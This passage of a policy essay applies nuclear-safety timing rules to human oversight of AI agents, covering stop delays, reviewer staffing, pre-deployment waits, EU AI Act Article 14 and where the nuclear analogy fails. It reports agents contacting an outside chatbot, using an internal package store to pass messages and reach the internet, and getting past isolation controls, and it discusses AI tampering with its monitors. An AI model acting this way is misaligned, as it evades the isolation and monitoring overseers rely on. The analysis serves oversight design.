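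An incident from September shows how little of the delay may come from the stop itself. An agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot, and 日本時事新聞 gives these times from OpenAI's account:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The monitoring system detects the behavior | Within 15 minutes |
| A person starts checking | 3 minutes later |
| OpenAI stops the job | After about 2½ hours |

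Thirty-five seconds is about 0.4% of two and a half hours. Most of those two and a half hours passed after somebody had started looking at the alert, presumably while people worked out what had happened and what to do. The new automatic stop should remove that delay for similar events. Where a person still has to decide, the company would need to measure and publish how long the decision takes, because the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order.

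Halting a model's output does not by itself stop a program that an agent has already started on another computer, or restore a file that the agent has deleted. A company should therefore count the time until the harm ends, which may be later than the last output.

### A wait before AI builds the next AI

People also need time to study a new model before it starts work. AI models increasingly help build their successors, so a flaw in one could affect the next before anyone finds it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues for slowing progress so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would include a speed limit on AI improving AI. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

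According to Gould and Bostock, Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in their own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Unlike a nuclear grace period, this waiting period is meant to delay the hazard so that people can work. In nuclear terms, it increases the time available. Whether it is long enough depends on the time required, here the time evaluators need to find a serious problem and decide what to do about it.

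OpenAI's two incidents give a rough idea of how long an investigation can take. After the September incident, the company kept its most capable models out of training and evaluation for 11 days while it looked for the cause. After the July incident, 52 days passed between the start of its security response and its published report. An investigation like September's would just fit into 14 days, but one like July's might not. In both cases staff already knew something had gone wrong, and a hidden flaw could take longer to find.

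A fixed wait would therefore work better as a minimum. ONR's formula for operators could apply almost unchanged. The new model would start helping with research after 60 days or when the evaluators had finished, whichever was later. Without the second condition, the company could start using the model on day 61 with half the tests still to do.

Gould and Bostock have a different objection. During the wait, researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. In the forecasting model Gould and Bostock used, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. The figures depend on many assumptions about future progress, but the objection is convincing. Even if a wait hardly slows the field, it may still give evaluators useful time with each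 model.

Other critics want much more time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and would rather pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. They disagree with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely, which can't be measured on a simulator.

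### Supervisors who cannot act in time

The best reason to borrow the nuclear rule is that it would reveal human supervision that exists only on paper. A company can truthfully tell its customers that a person oversees every agent, and that person may be well trained and have a working stop button, but still be unable to stop an agent before it does serious harm. Checking this requires comparing how long the person needs to stop the agent with how long the agent needs to do the harm, as in the database example.

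The comparison also shows when a company has too few reviewers. Suppose 200 agents each cause one alert per eight-hour shift, or 25 alerts an hour. If each alert takes a reviewer 13 minutes, the company needs more than five people working without a break. With only two reviewers, the backlog would grow by about 16 alerts every hour, and a reviewer might open an alert long after the time available had run out.

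Companies should not rely on reviewers' own estimates of how long they will take, because the nuclear operators in the Oak Ridge survey greatly underestimated their times. Companies should also allow for slow responses. If reviewers' times varied as widely as those of control room crews, a typical time of 16 minutes would mean that one response in 20 took 80 minutes or more. The two groups may differ, so a company can test its own reviewers by planting harmful actions among their normal work, and it could do this far more often than a nuclear plant can run simulator exercises.

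Article 14 of the EU AI Act already requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, but it sets no times for human action. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice when they go wrong, and disregard or reverse their output. Those people must also be able to stop the system in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

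Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly any of this must happen, much as the IAEA's design standard doesn't for reactor operators. A provider might argue that a stop button is enough, and a regulator could reply that oversight isn't effective if people always press the button too late. The time tests would give both of them something to measure. Such tests could still be written into technical standards before the requirements apply. The requirements were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the "digital omnibus" package, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

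The NRC's strategic plan for AI (2023) distinguishes four levels of AI involvement in a nuclear plant: AI that informs a person's decision, AI that works with a person on it, AI that decides under human supervision, and AI that decides alone. The time tests matter most at the third level, where someone has to notice a bad decision and correct it. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American regulators jointly recommend paying attention to how serious a failure of the AI would be and how much autonomy it has.

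An applicant would find it very hard to use a large neural network in a protection system under the existing American rules. Testing alone could not rule out common-cause failure, since exhaustive tests are already impractical for four ordinary sensors. The applicant would probably need a simpler, independent system that could shut the reactor down without the AI.

### Where the comparison breaks down

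Reactor analysts work from a fixed list of accidents, but nobody can write a complete list for AI systems that gain new abilities with each generation. OpenAI says this kind of growing complexity is why rigorous safety cases are so difficult. The nuclear list has had serious gaps too, as Three Mile Island and Fukushima showed, and symptom-based procedures now help crews deal with causes nobody foresaw. A company could similarly list harmful outcomes, such as lost data or unauthorised payments, without trying to predict every cause.

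This works for an agent with narrow access, since one without access to payments can't lose money by making them. It works less well for an agent that can write and run its own programs. In the July incident, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's agents used an internal store of software packages to pass messages and reach the internet. A list of permissions would have shown only that they could use the store. For agents like these, the company should admit that its list is incomplete and rely mainly on containment.

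The time available is also harder to estimate. Engineers can calculate when a reactor's water tank will boil dry, but an agent's speed depends on its model, its hardware and how many copies are running. 日本時事新聞 mentions that OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem. But companies can set their own limits by capping the number of actions or copies, or by adding a delay before changes take effect. They would have to repeat the analysis after every upgrade, as a nuclear licensee has to recheck its operator actions after raising a plant's power.

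Some harms leave a reviewer no time to act. Once an agent has sent a confidential file to a stranger, a stop order cannot bring it back, so under the time rule the company cannot count the reviewer as a safeguard and has to block the transfer in advance. Time tests are little use against mistakes that stay hidden for months, such as a subtle flaw in a program, because the reviewer may never get an alert.

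Regulators may also be too slow to set good action times. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. The American nuclear industry took 11 years to get from the first draft of N660 to ANS-58.8, and an AI rule with fixed times for each task could be out of date within months. It would make more sense for regulators to prescribe how to measure the times and have companies repeat the measurements for each new model.

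The most serious objection is that a capable AI system might interfere with the monitoring that raises the alarm, since OpenAI's models have already got past controls that were supposed to isolate them. A reactor's instruments can mislead its operators, as the light for the stuck relief valve did, but a reactor can't work around its sensors. Companies can put the controls out of the agent's reach and make the agent stop if the controls fail, as OpenAI has tried to do with Control Room. Adding monitors helps less than adding pressure sensors to a reactor, because an agent that finds a weakness the monitors share could use it every time.

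A company should therefore analyse each hazard again, assuming that no alert arrives. In the database example, the automatic pause fails this test, but keeping deleted records for a day still gives people a chance to recover them. Because an alert may not arrive, the time tests are better at ruling out human oversight than at proving that it works. If a reviewer is too slow even with a perfect alert, the company has to automate the protection or change the agent's access. When the reviewer is fast enough, the company still has to show that the alert will come.

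Finally, stopping is not always safe. Pausing a research job usually only delays the work, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave doctors unable to use either the old system or the new one. Reactor designers face the same problem because of decay heat, which the fuel keeps producing after shutdown. For each use of an agent, the company would have to decide in advance what a safe state is and how to reach it without the agent. It might restore the previous version of the records or hand control to simpler software. If no safe state exists, the company should create one before it gives the agent the job.

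The right default also depends on who relies on the system. Refusing all output when the controls fail makes sense for OpenAI's research jobs, where a false alarm mostly harms the company itself. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking its public services offline. A company would need to show that hospitals could manage without a model they use before applying the same default to it.
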